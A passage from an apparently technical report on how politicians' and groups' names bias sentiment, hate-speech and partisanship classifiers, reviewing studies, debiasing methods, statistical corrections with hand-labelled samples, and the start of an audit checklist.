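Politicians who appear in none of the labelled examples are a useful control. The classifier can't have learned anything about them directly from the labels, so if their names shift scores consistently, the base model is the more likely source. The Polish list had only two such politicians, but an auditor can add more.

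A developer can also balance the data before training. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* for a classifier that detects biased wording in news. They kept equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences within each of five groups of outlets, from left to right, which reduced their labelled sentences by a quarter, from 64,712 to 48,330. This prevents the classifier from using an outlet's political side as a shortcut, but it can still use a politician's name as one because names weren't balanced.

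### What annotators bring to the labels

A low rating for a post about a politician can come from what the post says or from the rater's opinion of the politician. To separate the two, an auditor can give the same posts to two groups of annotators, showing one group the name and the other only "the politician". The auditor then trains one classifier on each group's ratings, using identical texts with the names included. If only the classifier trained on ratings from annotators who saw the names has a party gap, the gap comes from their knowledge of the names. Some of this influence may be legitimate, for example where knowing the name helps an annotator recognise sarcasm.

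Nobody ran this test on the Polish model. Plisiecki and colleagues instead argue indirectly. Their annotators agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.60 (1 would be perfect agreement), and they take this as a sign that the ratings reflected the readers more than the texts. But the level of agreement doesn't show whether the ratings favour a party, since random disagreement can lower it without any political bias and a shared dislike of one party can raise it.

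When the label describes only the wording of a text, hiding names from annotators is an easy precaution. Recruiting a politically balanced team is harder. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that nobody knows which personal differences matter, and that balancing many of them would take a very large team. They think a balanced team could work for a narrow study in which the relevant bias is known in advance.

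When language models replace human annotators, any bias in the labels comes from the models instead. Horych and colleagues had three small models label their sentences by majority vote, then trained a classifier on the results. On two standard test sets, it performed about as well as a classifier trained on human labels, or better, but it was less precise and changed its answers more when the input changed slightly. A majority vote removes errors that only one model makes, but if a politician's name shifts all three models' labels in the same direction, the vote keeps that shift and the new classifier is trained on it.

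### How strongly people and models link sentiment to ideology

Models can also use the same evidence as people but give it more weight. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested this on 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, which rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task labelled the same articles. Llama also scored how positively each article treated each of its topics. Every comparison used the same sentiment scores, so only the ideology labels varied.

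The method, double machine learning, first uses the list of topics an article covers to predict its ideology label and, separately, the sentiment toward each topic. It then estimates how much the unexplained part of the label changes with the unexplained part of the sentiment. The labels are coded as 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right, so an effect of 0.1 is a shift of a tenth of a category to the right.

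When an article's sentiment toward Donald Trump was one standard deviation more positive, the experts' label moved 0.043 to the right, Llama's moved 0.106 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's moved 0.045. A second analysis compared articles at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sentiment toward Trump.

| Who labelled the articles | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.158 |
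| GPT-4o-mini, original | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.316 |

The 95% interval for the experts' figure is wide, from −0.001 to 0.270, and includes the estimate for the original GPT-4o-mini. The claim that untuned models double or triple the human effect is therefore rough.

Of the 20 topics with the most articles, six had a significant effect for all four labellers, who agreed on the direction of each effect. Positive treatment of Trump or the Republican Party moved labels to the right, and positive treatment of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare moved them to the left. The labellers agreed less on the other topics. "White House" and "Defense and Security" had a significant effect only for Llama, in the opposite direction to the other three estimates. For "Politics", GPT-4o-mini's estimate changed sign after fine-tuning, though neither estimate was significant.

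The main weakness is that Llama both scored the sentiment and labelled the articles, and no person checked its sentiment scores. If Llama wrongly scores an article as friendly to Trump, it may also label that article right-leaning for the same reason, which would strengthen the measured link between sentiment and label. The original GPT-4o-mini also showed a strong link, even though it hadn't scored the sentiment, so shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole pattern. The untuned models may also have used the label "centre" less often than the experts did, which would make every effect look larger.

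Fine-tuning also brought GPT-4o-mini closer to the experts in accuracy, raising its F1 score from 0.50 to 0.72. But accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, since Llama scored slightly higher (0.55) than the original GPT-4o-mini and overstated the link more. Fine-tuning also requires human labels, so it can pass on the annotators' bias while reducing the model's.

### The text behind the base model

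To test whether the base model contributes to the shift, a developer can train two different base models on the same labelled examples. In the Bengali audit, replacing mBERT with BanglaBERT reversed which community was favoured for four of 19 datasets. This shows that the choice of base model matters, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the change.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) isolated the political content of the training text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. The experiment is dated because it used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards, but its design is still the clearest.

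1. They collected news articles and Reddit posts from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, which gave six collections of about the same size. A classifier removed text that looked hateful.
2. They continued RoBERTa's training on each collection separately.
3. They measured each version's leaning with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. The model filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".
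4. They took the four left and right versions and the original RoBERTa, and trained each to detect hate speech and misinformation. The labelled examples and settings were identical, so only the added political text differed.

Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the questionnaire's social scale, which runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most other shifts were small. Overall performance on hate speech hardly changed. On one of the two datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless posts) stayed between 88.3% and 88.8% for all five models. Performance on misinformation fell more, from 88.8% for the original model to 88.6% and 87.8% for the two left versions and 86.5% and 86.0% for the two right versions.

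The next table gives the scores for hate speech against each group, out of 100.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 89.85 | 89.50 | 89.74 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 91.55 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
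| Latino people | 91.28 | 91.15 | 89.97 | 89.31 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning versions at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The table supports the first claim fairly well, since both left versions beat both right versions at detecting hate against women and against Black, Muslim, LGBTQ+, Asian and Latino people. The evidence for the second is thin. One right version is the best of the four at detecting hate against men, but the other is the worst. For hate against Christians, only the version trained on right-leaning news stands out.

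Most of the differences between versions are also only one or two points. A single version's overall scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points between runs, and scores for single groups, which are based on fewer posts, probably varied more. The differences between groups are larger. All four versions did worse on hate against men than on hate against Asian people, by 3.7 to 6 points, so the political leaning of the added text can't be the main cause of that gap.

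In misinformation detection, the left versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right versions did the reverse. The original RoBERTa flagged two false passages that some of these versions did not. Both right versions failed to flag one about Trump's claims of record crime, and both left versions failed to flag one about Bernie Sanders's claims on water prices in Flint.

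The experiment shows that ordinary political text, with hateful material filtered out, can change which errors a classifier makes. It does not measure name sensitivity, because it used different posts about each group instead of swapping the names within the same posts.

Feng and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by combining the differently trained versions into one classifier. Balanced accuracy rose from 88.8% for the best single version to 90.2% on the first hate speech dataset, and from 88.6% to 90.9% on misinformation. But combining models usually helps even when they were all trained on the same text, because their random errors partly cancel. The right comparison would be a combination of four copies of RoBERTa trained on the same text from different random starts. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether the differences between target groups shrank, and running several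 models takes several times as much computation.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) later examined ordinary training text, sampling documents from six datasets behind three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. Only about 5% of documents in the main training datasets had a clear leaning. The share was about 2.5% in the smaller datasets that teach a model to follow instructions, but the imbalance was greatest in those datasets.

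Language models did the counting, and they may have political biases of their own. On a set of labelled news articles, they recognised 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance could be larger. But well over 90% of the documents counted were neutral, so even a low rate of false positives could distort the ratio if the errors favoured one side.

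Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the models' positions. The correlation was 0.88, and most models already showed it before they were trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea that models absorb political positions from text. However, the correlation covers only eight issues, and the datasets' positions were so similar that the comparison can show little. It also concerns positions on policy, which differ from feelings about politicians. A researcher could test names directly by taking one of these open models, measuring the tone of the training passages that mention each politician, and checking whether that tone predicts how far the name shifts a label.

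### The prompt

With a prompted model, an auditor can keep the names and sentences the same and change only the instructions. The result is hard to interpret unless the auditor also tracks accuracy. When Elbouanani and colleagues chose a prompt for their test of 1,319 politicians, Llama 3-8B had an F1 score of 0.38 in English with no worked examples, 0.66 with six and 0.59 with nine. If the party gap also changed between these prompts, much of that change could come from the model doing the task better or worse.

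In the Austrian test of party cues, Vallejo Vera and Driggers asked the models, in three separate prompts, to answer as an average citizen, to answer as a citizen with little information, and to disregard the party in the statement. The effect kept roughly the same size and direction, though all three prompts made the models somewhat more positive about statements attributed to the Greens and the Social Democrats. Raising the temperature to 1 and 1.25 mostly added randomness, and similar party effects remained.

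Telling a model to ignore the party probably fails because the party's name is still part of the input from which the model computes its answer. Models released since may follow such an instruction better than these four, which date from 2024 or earlier, but a user should test that before relying on it. Deleting the party's name from the statement works with any model, but it removes context that would have helped with ambiguous statements. It also leaves in any slogans or typical phrases that identify the party.

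### Removing the training texts that name politicians

If the labelled examples are the source of the shift, a developer can delete those that mention the politicians. Plisiecki and colleagues removed 459 such texts, just under 6% of their training set, and retrained the Polish model. The table gives the share of variance in the scores explained by party and gender. The adjusted figures correct for fitting five differences to only 22 politicians.

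| Test text | Before | After | Before, adjusted | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Neutral sentences | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Political sentences | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.56 | −0.18 |

In both kinds of sentence, party and gender now explained no more than chance would. Some of the pattern may remain for bare names (p = 0.076). Civic Coalition's estimated advantage over the governing coalition fell from 5.83 points to 1.55, but Third Way's fell only from 5.73 to 3.70.

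The gap between Civic Coalition and the governing coalition narrowed almost entirely because the estimated score for a man from the governing coalition rose, from 45.4 to 49.5. The score for a man from Civic Coalition stayed at about 51. The deleted texts had therefore mainly been lowering governing politicians' scores, which makes sense because the leader of their main party appeared in the most posts.

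Plisiecki and colleagues nevertheless advise against deleting training texts that name politicians. A search for surnames misses indirect references and can mix up people who share a surname, such as the Kaczyński twins. Deletion also doesn't change what the base model learned earlier. And it removes examples of how people write about politicians, which is the language a political scientist most needs the classifier to handle. Masking the names instead would preserve more of that language.

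### Replacing the name before classification

Changing the input works whatever the source of the shift, and is often the only option for someone who uses a commercial model. The simplest version replaces every name with the same placeholder, such as "[PERSON]". Two sentences that differ only in the name then become identical and must get the same score.

Masking can remove information that the task needs. "He is like Hitler" becomes "He is like [PERSON]", which is no longer an insult. If a definition of hate speech protects religions but not professions, a classifier can't label "Death to all [GROUP]" correctly without knowing the group. When one politician attacks another, identical placeholders hide which one is the target, though numbered placeholders solve this. Masking also hides that the person under attack is a Democrat, which is useful for predicting an outlet's leaning. Other words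 can also reveal the masked term. In Garg and colleagues' examples, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", the building still reveals the faith.

Replacing a politician's name with an invented one keeps the sentence natural. When Elbouanani and colleagues did this, the labels became more consistent, and accuracy rose slightly for most combinations of model and language. Most of the differences between political sides disappeared.

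Some of the shift remained because each replacement name kept the gender and country of the real politician. Women's names still scored higher, which helped the left because it had more of them, and Russian names still scored lower, which hurt the far left. The invented names "Talita Ribeiro" and "Vladimir Antonov" averaged +0.036 and −0.057. Drawing every replacement from one shared pool, whatever the real politician's gender or origin, would prevent this. But it would produce odd text, such as a Finnish minister with a Brazilian name, and in languages like Arabic an editor would have to change verbs to match the new name's gender. Like masking, an invented name also prevents the classifier from using knowledge about the real person.

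Averaging over several names is a way to avoid depending on any single replacement. The program puts K names into the sentence in turn, classifies each version and takes the mean:

averaged score(x) = [f(x, n₁) + f(x, n₂) + … + f(x, n_K)] ÷ K

In the invented newspaper example, the sentence about a party opening its conference scored 0.80 for Harbour and 0.20 for Meadow, so after averaging both versions get 0.50. The sentence about a botched conference scored 0.97 and 0.69, so both get 0.83. If every text uses the same K names, the original name can't affect the result. The choice of names still matters, because a list of ten unpopular politicians would lower every score. Averaging also takes K times as much computation, and it fails wherever a swapped name makes the sentence false. None of the political audits described so far tested averaging, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The closest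 precedent that Garg and colleagues mention is a method that averages over a hidden trait such as the author's gender.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

A developer who controls training can instead teach the classifier to treat both members of a counterfactual pair alike. Garg and colleagues compared three ways of doing this for a toxicity model trained on Wikipedia comments. All three used 35 identity terms, and the test included 12 other terms that none of them had used.

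- Masking replaced the identity terms with one placeholder.
- Adding counterfactual examples meant copying training comments with another identity term and giving each copy the original's label.
- The penalty left the examples alone but charged the model for treating a pair differently.

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The penalty adds a second part to it:

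total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum over comments of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x′ is the comment x with its identity terms swapped at random, and g is the log odds, the model's score before it is converted to a probability. For "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", the baseline model's log odds were about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8 times λ to the loss. With a larger λ, training puts more weight on closing such gaps, even if the model then gets more labels wrong.

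| Method | Mean gap, trained terms | Mean gap, new terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | "Some people are Muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual examples | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gaps in the table come from harmless comments. Masking closed the gap completely, but the model learned to treat the placeholder itself as a sign of toxicity. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all three harmless sentences, two of which the baseline did not flag. Adding counterfactual examples helped only a little, and it widened the gap on artificial test sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. The penalty gave the best result on the trained terms. No method helped much with new terms, so a list that covers Muslims and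 Jews offers little protection to Sikhs.

All the methods ranked comments about as well as the baseline, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. The drawback appears only in comments that mention an identity term, where the methods that reduced the gap correctly classified more of the harmless comments but missed more of the toxic ones. With λ at 5, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 depended on the particular group, so a classifier that treats all groups alike was bound to have difficulty with them, but this doesn't explain the other 56.

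Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but it made little difference. The model had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically, and it used those representations for toxic comments as well.

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found a similar drawback in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. They took 2,649 posts that mentioned at least one of 85 social groups and used four methods to produce thousands of versions naming other groups. Two of the methods used a language model to rewrite the posts. The researchers then trained the Dutch model BERTje further on each set and tested it on short templates, half harmless ("hug" plus a group) and half toxic ("destroy" plus a group). The gap here is based on labels, so a gap of 0.36 means that roughly 36 of 100 swaps changed the label.

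| Test templates | Before | After, range over the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, all groups | 0.36 | 0.001 to 0.011 |
| Toxic, all groups | 0.11 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Harmless, religious terms | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Toxic, religious terms | 0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Harmless, ideological terms | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Toxic, ideological terms | 0.01 | 0.19 to 0.39 |

The name of a religion stopped changing the classifiers' predictions for harmless sentences but started changing them for toxic ones. The average over both kinds of sentence fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, which hides the increase for toxic sentences. Overall accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%, but the classifiers correctly labelled only about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%.

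Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. One method turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young", and another turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". The classifier's greater caution after training may be another, simpler reason. The original classifier readily labelled posts offensive, so it labelled nearly every toxic template toxic whichever group it named. After training, it could label the same template toxic for one group and not for another. Bauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the gain in accuracy may come partly from the larger amount of training data.

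A developer who adds training examples with swapped names should leave out any where the swap could change the correct label, because the copied label could then be wrong and the classifier would learn from the mistake.

### Word lists

Plisiecki and colleagues recommend considering word lists, a much older method that gives each emotional word a fixed value and scores a text by averaging the values of its words. People rate each word alone, out of context, so their dislike of a politician has little chance to affect the values. If neither of two names is on the list, swapping them can't change the score. Anyone can read the list and correct an entry, which nobody can do with a neural network's parameters. Plisiecki and colleagues admit that the loss of accuracy is severe.

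Word lists can also be biased. A list that rates "justice" or "freedom" as positive raises the score of any text that mentions a party with that word in its name. Surnames such as Savage and Young cause the same problem. Ratings also reflect the opinions of the people who give them. Secular students, for example, may rate "church" or "prayer" lower than believers would. A developer can find and correct such entries.

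Differences in subject matter are harder to correct. A party that talks mostly about crime uses more negative words than one that talks mostly about schools, even when it is praising the police. A sentiment word list also doesn't identify the target of a word, so a report that a minister "condemned the brutal attack" counts against the minister. Swapping names would reveal no bias, because every name gets the same wrong score.

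## How the shift distorts findings about parties and communities

Researchers usually run an opinion classifier over thousands of texts and then compare groups, for example by the share of negative coverage each party receives. A name effect too small to matter for any one sentence can determine the result of such a comparison.

Suppose a newspaper archive contains 100,000 sentences about the Harbour Party, 40% of them negative, and 100,000 about the Meadow Party, 42% negative. One classifier gets 10% of the sentences wrong at random, regardless of party. It labels 42% of the Harbour sentences and 43.6% of the Meadow sentences negative. Most of its errors cancel out, so the gap shrinks a little, but Meadow still has the worse coverage. Another classifier mislabels three in every 100 Harbour sentences as negative because of the name "Harbour", and makes no other mistakes. It labels 43% of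 the Harbour sentences and 42% of the Meadow sentences negative, which reverses the ranking. This classifier is right about 98.5% of all the sentences, while the one with the correct ranking is right about only 90%.

More text makes the problem worse. With 1,000 sentences per party, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, so a careful researcher would report no clear difference. With 100,000, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, and Harbour's false one-point lead looks like a firm finding. The three-point shift is also modest, much smaller than the shift for Donald Trump's name in the test of 1,319 politicians.

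If the Harbour shift stays at three points, it cancels when a researcher compares Harbour's coverage this year with last year's, or in one newspaper with another. It doesn't cancel in comparisons between parties, and it may not cancel over time if the party changes its leader.

### Counting party supporters in India

Garimella and Datta (2024), in *Unraveling the Dynamics of Television Debates and Social Media Engagement*, studied a debate show on Republic TV, India's most-watched English-language news channel. The show promotes a new hashtag for each debate. They identified 50,580 Twitter users who had used at least three of its 2022 hashtags, and trained a classifier to recognise supporters of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) from users' recent tweets. The classifier labelled 24,149 of these users (47.7%) as supporters.

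They then checked the classifier by hand on 500 other users.

| | Classified as supporter | Classified as other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJP supporter | 207 | 31 | 238 |
| Other | 9 | 253 | 262 |

The classifier's sensitivity, the share of real supporters it finds, is 207/238, or 0.87. Its specificity, the share of other users it correctly leaves out, is 253/262, or 0.97. It misses supporters more often than it invents them, so 47.7% is probably too low. The measured share is a mixture of supporters found and others wrongly flagged:

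measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.477 + 0.966 − 1) ÷ (0.870 + 0.966 − 1) = 0.53

The corrected share is therefore about 53%, which adds about 2,700 supporters and turns a minority into a small majority. Because the check covered only 500 users, the 95% interval is about 50% to 56%.

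All this assumes that the two error rates also hold for the show's Twitter audience, and they may not. Garimella and Datta took their training examples from politicians, from accounts known to post party hashtags in a coordinated way, and from users of partisan hashtags, and they gave the 500 test users a similar balance of supporters and others. People who merely watch the show are probably harder to classify than such committed accounts. If the classifier wrongly flagged more than 12% of non-supporters in the audience, instead of 3.4%, the true share would be below the reported 47.7%, and the correction above would move the estimate in the wrong direction. The person checking also looked at each profile after the classifier had labelled it, which can overstate agreement.

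### When one correction is not enough

Garimella and Datta looked at the nine users whom the classifier had wrongly flagged as BJP supporters and found that most had used the word "Hindu" in a non-political sense. Some hostility classifiers use the same kind of shortcut when they flag harmless mentions of Muslims. The false positive rate may therefore depend on how often people write about religion.

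Suppose that BJP supporters make up 40% of the people tweeting about a temple debate and the same share of those tweeting about inflation. The classifier correctly identifies 87% of the supporters in both audiences. It wrongly flags 12% of the other users in the temple audience, because many of them write about Hindu festivals, but only 3% in the inflation audience. As a result, it labels 42% of the temple audience and 36.6% of the inflation audience as supporters. Applying the overall correction to both raises these figures to about 46% and 40%. This widens the false gap from 5.4 points to more than 6, because the formula divides every difference by the same number below one. The gap can be removed only by using separate error rates for the two audiences.

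Nine errors are far too few to estimate such rates. "Most" of nine could mean as few as five people, and the overall false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Nobody counted how many of the 253 correctly classified users had also written "Hindu" in a non-political sense, so the effect has not been measured, though the remark is a reason to look further.

It does cast doubt on another of the study's findings, that BJP supporters tweet more about religion than other users do. If the classifier uses religious words to identify supporters, it creates part of that difference itself. So does the definition of a supporter, which includes Hindu religious accounts. The finding that the show favours the BJP is better supported, because it comes from hashtags that the researchers coded by hand. Of these, 34% were against the opposition, 28% were for the BJP and 2.1% were against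 it.

### A Welsh news site

Parry-Jones (2026), in *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?*, compared how the news site Nation.Cymru covered Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists, from 2022 to 2026. A small trained classifier first detected whether the text around each mention of a party contained biased language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a prompted language model, then classified whether the bias was directed at that party and scored it from −1 to 1.

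| | Reform UK | Plaid Cymru |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in news articles | 7,237 | 8,346 |
| Biased language about the party | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| Average score of those mentions | −0.735 | −0.211 |

The study separated the target of each opinion from the speaker. In "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", for example, "devastating" describes the policy, not Plaid. Without this step, the study would have counted a third of the biased mentions for or against the wrong party. Parry-Jones also reviewed 50 of the model's answers and agreed with 92% of them. The most common problem was that the model judged another party named nearby, which happened in about 6% of the mentions it accepted.

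Parry-Jones did not swap the parties' names or report agreement separately for each party. The model could have been right about every Plaid mention and wrong about one in six Reform mentions without changing the overall figure of four disagreements in 50. A name could also make the trained classifier more likely to pass a sentence on and then lower the language model's score for it.

Even so, the ranking is probably right, because names alone would have to account for about half of Reform's biased mentions to close the gap with Plaid. A second analysis, covering four parties, makes a general left–right bias an unlikely explanation. Plaid received much more favourable treatment than the other three, while Labour, which is also centre-left, scored about as low as Reform and the Conservatives. Plaid's own reputation could still have helped it. The claim that Reform attracts biased language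 at twice Plaid's rate is less certain than the ranking.

### Hostility in three parliaments

*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (Iakovlev, 2026) measures how politicians in Britain, Hungary and Italy speak about their opponents. A language model lists every political actor named in a speech and rates the speaker's attitude to each from −5 to 5. Iakovlev averages each party's ratings of the other parties, giving more weight to those that politicians mention more often. He then combines these averages according to vote share.

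Iakovlev withheld the speaker's name and party from the model because they might bias it toward predicting hostility to the other side. This helps guard against party cues, though a speech often reveals who is speaking. The targets' names stayed in the text because the method requires them.

A name effect on targets can make the party that the model rates too negatively look more civil than its rival. Suppose two parties speak about each other equally harshly, with a true average of −1 in both directions. If the model rates every mention of the first party 0.5 too low, the second party's measured hostility rises to 1.5. The first party's stays at 1 because the score leaves out what politicians say about their own party.

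Human coders checked samples of 45 to 92 speeches per country. The model's ratings differed from theirs by 0.85 points on average in Hungary, 1.48 in Britain and 1.53 in Italy. These averages ignore the direction of the errors, and Iakovlev reports them by country, not by target party. An average error of 1.5 points could be harmless scatter, or it could come largely from ratings that are too low for one party's politicians. The paper's main validation also does not include a name swap.

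Changes over time are more trustworthy than differences between parties. Labour's hostility to its opponents fell sharply when it entered government in 1997, and a fixed classifier bias tied to Conservative names would not produce a sudden fall that year. However, the politicians Labour mentioned may have changed after the election, which could explain some of the fall.

### Praise and attack on American television

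In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.5 million news segments broadcast by six American stations between 2013 and early 2025. GPT-4o labelled about 86,000 segments, and the researchers trained neural networks on half of these labels to classify the rest. The labels record, among other things, whether a segment criticises or supports each party's views.

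They checked the language model more thoroughly than the Welsh and parliamentary studies did. Three research assistants labelled 250 segments, and GPT-4o's scores for overall partisanship correlated with theirs at 0.92. Agreement was just as high for segments broadcast after the model's training data ended, so it hadn't simply memorised the programmes. Four other models, chosen for their different political leanings, gave the same main results.

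None of these checks isolates the effect of a name. A model can learn a politician's reputation from training data that doesn't include a particular programme. Several models can share a name effect, as in the test of 1,319 politicians, and the research assistants were shown the same names as the models.

The error rates the researchers published differ by party. GPT-4o found 75% of the segments that people had labelled as critical of Democratic views, but 61% of those critical of Republican views. For supportive segments, it found 79% for Republicans and 62% for Democrats. Even after including the segments it wrongly flagged, the model undercounted all four categories, by different amounts. The table shows how the stations' figures would change if the same undercounting applied to them.

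| | Reported share of segments | Flagged by GPT-4o for every 100 flagged by people | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, critical of Democrats | 61.6% | 84 | 73% |
| MSNBC, critical of Republicans | 52.5% | 73 | 72% |
| Fox News, supportive of Republicans | 69.8% | 89 | 79% |
| MSNBC, supportive of Democrats | 39.3% | 73 | 54% |

One of the study's central findings still holds after the adjustment, that Fox News supported its own side more than it attacked the other, while MSNBC did the reverse. But Fox News's nine-point lead in criticising the other side shrinks to between one and two points.

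The adjusted shares are only an illustration. Dutta and colleagues picked the 250 segments to cover all topics and degrees of partisanship evenly, so the sample doesn't resemble ordinary news, and the neural networks add errors of their own. If people found each kind of criticism in about a third of the segments, the gap between 75% and 61% has a standard error of 7 points and could be partly chance. The gap may also have nothing to do with names, for example if criticism of Republicans was more often indirect. Whatever the cause, any difference in error rates between the parties distorts the comparison between stations.

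Fulay and Roy (2023) planned for this problem in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen*, a study of political hostility on Twitter and Reddit. They drew their 4,399 labelled posts separately for left-wing and right-wing authors and targets, and reported the classifier's errors for each side. It classified about 81% of posts correctly for both kinds of target, but slightly undercounted hostility to the left and overcounted hostility to the right, flagging about 97 and 103 posts respectively for every 100 that people did. This tilt is too small to undermine a large contrast, such as the one between politicians and journalists, but it would make a difference of a few per cent between the two sides doubtful. Fulay and Roy did not report a name swap, so the source of the tilt is unknown.

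### Correcting the estimate with hand-labelled texts

A researcher can remove the bias from a total without finding its cause or improving the classifier. The method is to draw a random sample from the texts under study, have people label it, and measure how far the machine's labels are off on average:

corrected share = machine's share in all texts + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

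Here a negative text counts as 1 and any other as 0. In the invented archive, the classifier labels 43% of the Harbour sentences negative. If people label 500 random Harbour sentences and find 15 fewer negative ones than the classifier did, the average difference is −15/500, or −3 percentage points. Adding this to the classifier's 43% gives a corrected share of 40%.

This estimate is right on average over repeated samples, however bad the classifier is, because the random sample has the same average error as the whole collection. It doesn't require error rates measured on other data to apply to this collection. Garimella and Datta could have corrected the share of BJP supporters this way if they had drawn their 500 test users at random from the 50,580 in the debate audience.

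A better classifier makes the estimate more precise. If the machine's labels differ from the human labels on 12% of the Harbour sentences, the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Using the 500 human labels alone would give 2.2 points, so adding the machine's labels improves precision about as much as having people label 500 more sentences. The estimate is still not precise enough to rank the two parties, whose true shares differ by only two points. To reduce the standard error of that gap to 0.7 points, people would have to label about 5,000 sentences for each party, assuming the same rate of disagreement for both.

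Each party also needs its own sample. If the researcher pools the sentences, the average error is −1.5 points, because the classifier makes no mistakes about Meadow. Subtracting 1.5 from both parties gives Harbour 41.5% and Meadow 40.5%, so the ranking is still wrong. The same applies to topics and communities. A researcher who wants to compare temple debates with inflation debates needs a separate sample of each.

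Simple random sampling is wasteful when the texts of interest are rare. The researcher can sample some kinds of text more heavily, as long as each text's chance of selection is known and above zero. The researcher then weights each human correction by one divided by that chance, so a sentence with a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 sentences.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions, and Dutta and colleagues used it to check one of their own. With machine labels alone, segments that supported Republican views scored 17.1 points more conservative on a 100-point scale, other features being equal. With the human corrections, the figure was 21.4, and its standard error rose from 0.16 to 2.8. A small link between inflammatory language and conservative slant went from 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.16, to −3.5, with a standard error of 2.5, and could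 no longer be distinguished from zero. The original standard errors were so small because they were calculated as if the machine's labels were all correct. Dutta and colleagues did not apply the method to the stations' shares of praise and criticism, where the unequal error rates matter most.

The correction can only bring the estimate to what the human labellers would have found if they had labelled everything, so any dislike they have of Harbour will still affect it. Hiding names from the labellers therefore helps here too, when the label can be assigned without them, and they shouldn't see the classifier's answer either.

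## What an audit should check, record and repeat

An audit determines whether a classifier is good enough for a particular use. Das and colleagues describe audits as outside evaluations that rely only on a system's outputs, but Singh and colleagues assessed a model that another team in their company had built. An outsider has less reason to be lenient but can't inspect the labelled examples unless the developer shares them. If the developer refuses, the auditor should report that nobody outside the company checked the labels.

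### Seven checks in order

The order matters because an early failure can make later results meaningless. For example, error rates mean little if the labels used to calculate them are harsher on one party. The auditor sets the numerical limits in the last column before the test.

| Check | Question | Evidence | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and use | What does the label describe, and what will people do with it? | A written definition that covers party cues and sarcasm, plus the threshold, languages and kinds of text in actual use | Two people apply the definition to the same name swap and disagree about whether the label should change |
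| 2. Label quality | Do people label texts about each party and community equally well? | Two or more independent labels per text, agreement for each group, and a sample labelled with the names hidden | Agreement is below the minimum for any group, or hiding the names moves one group's labels by more than the limit |
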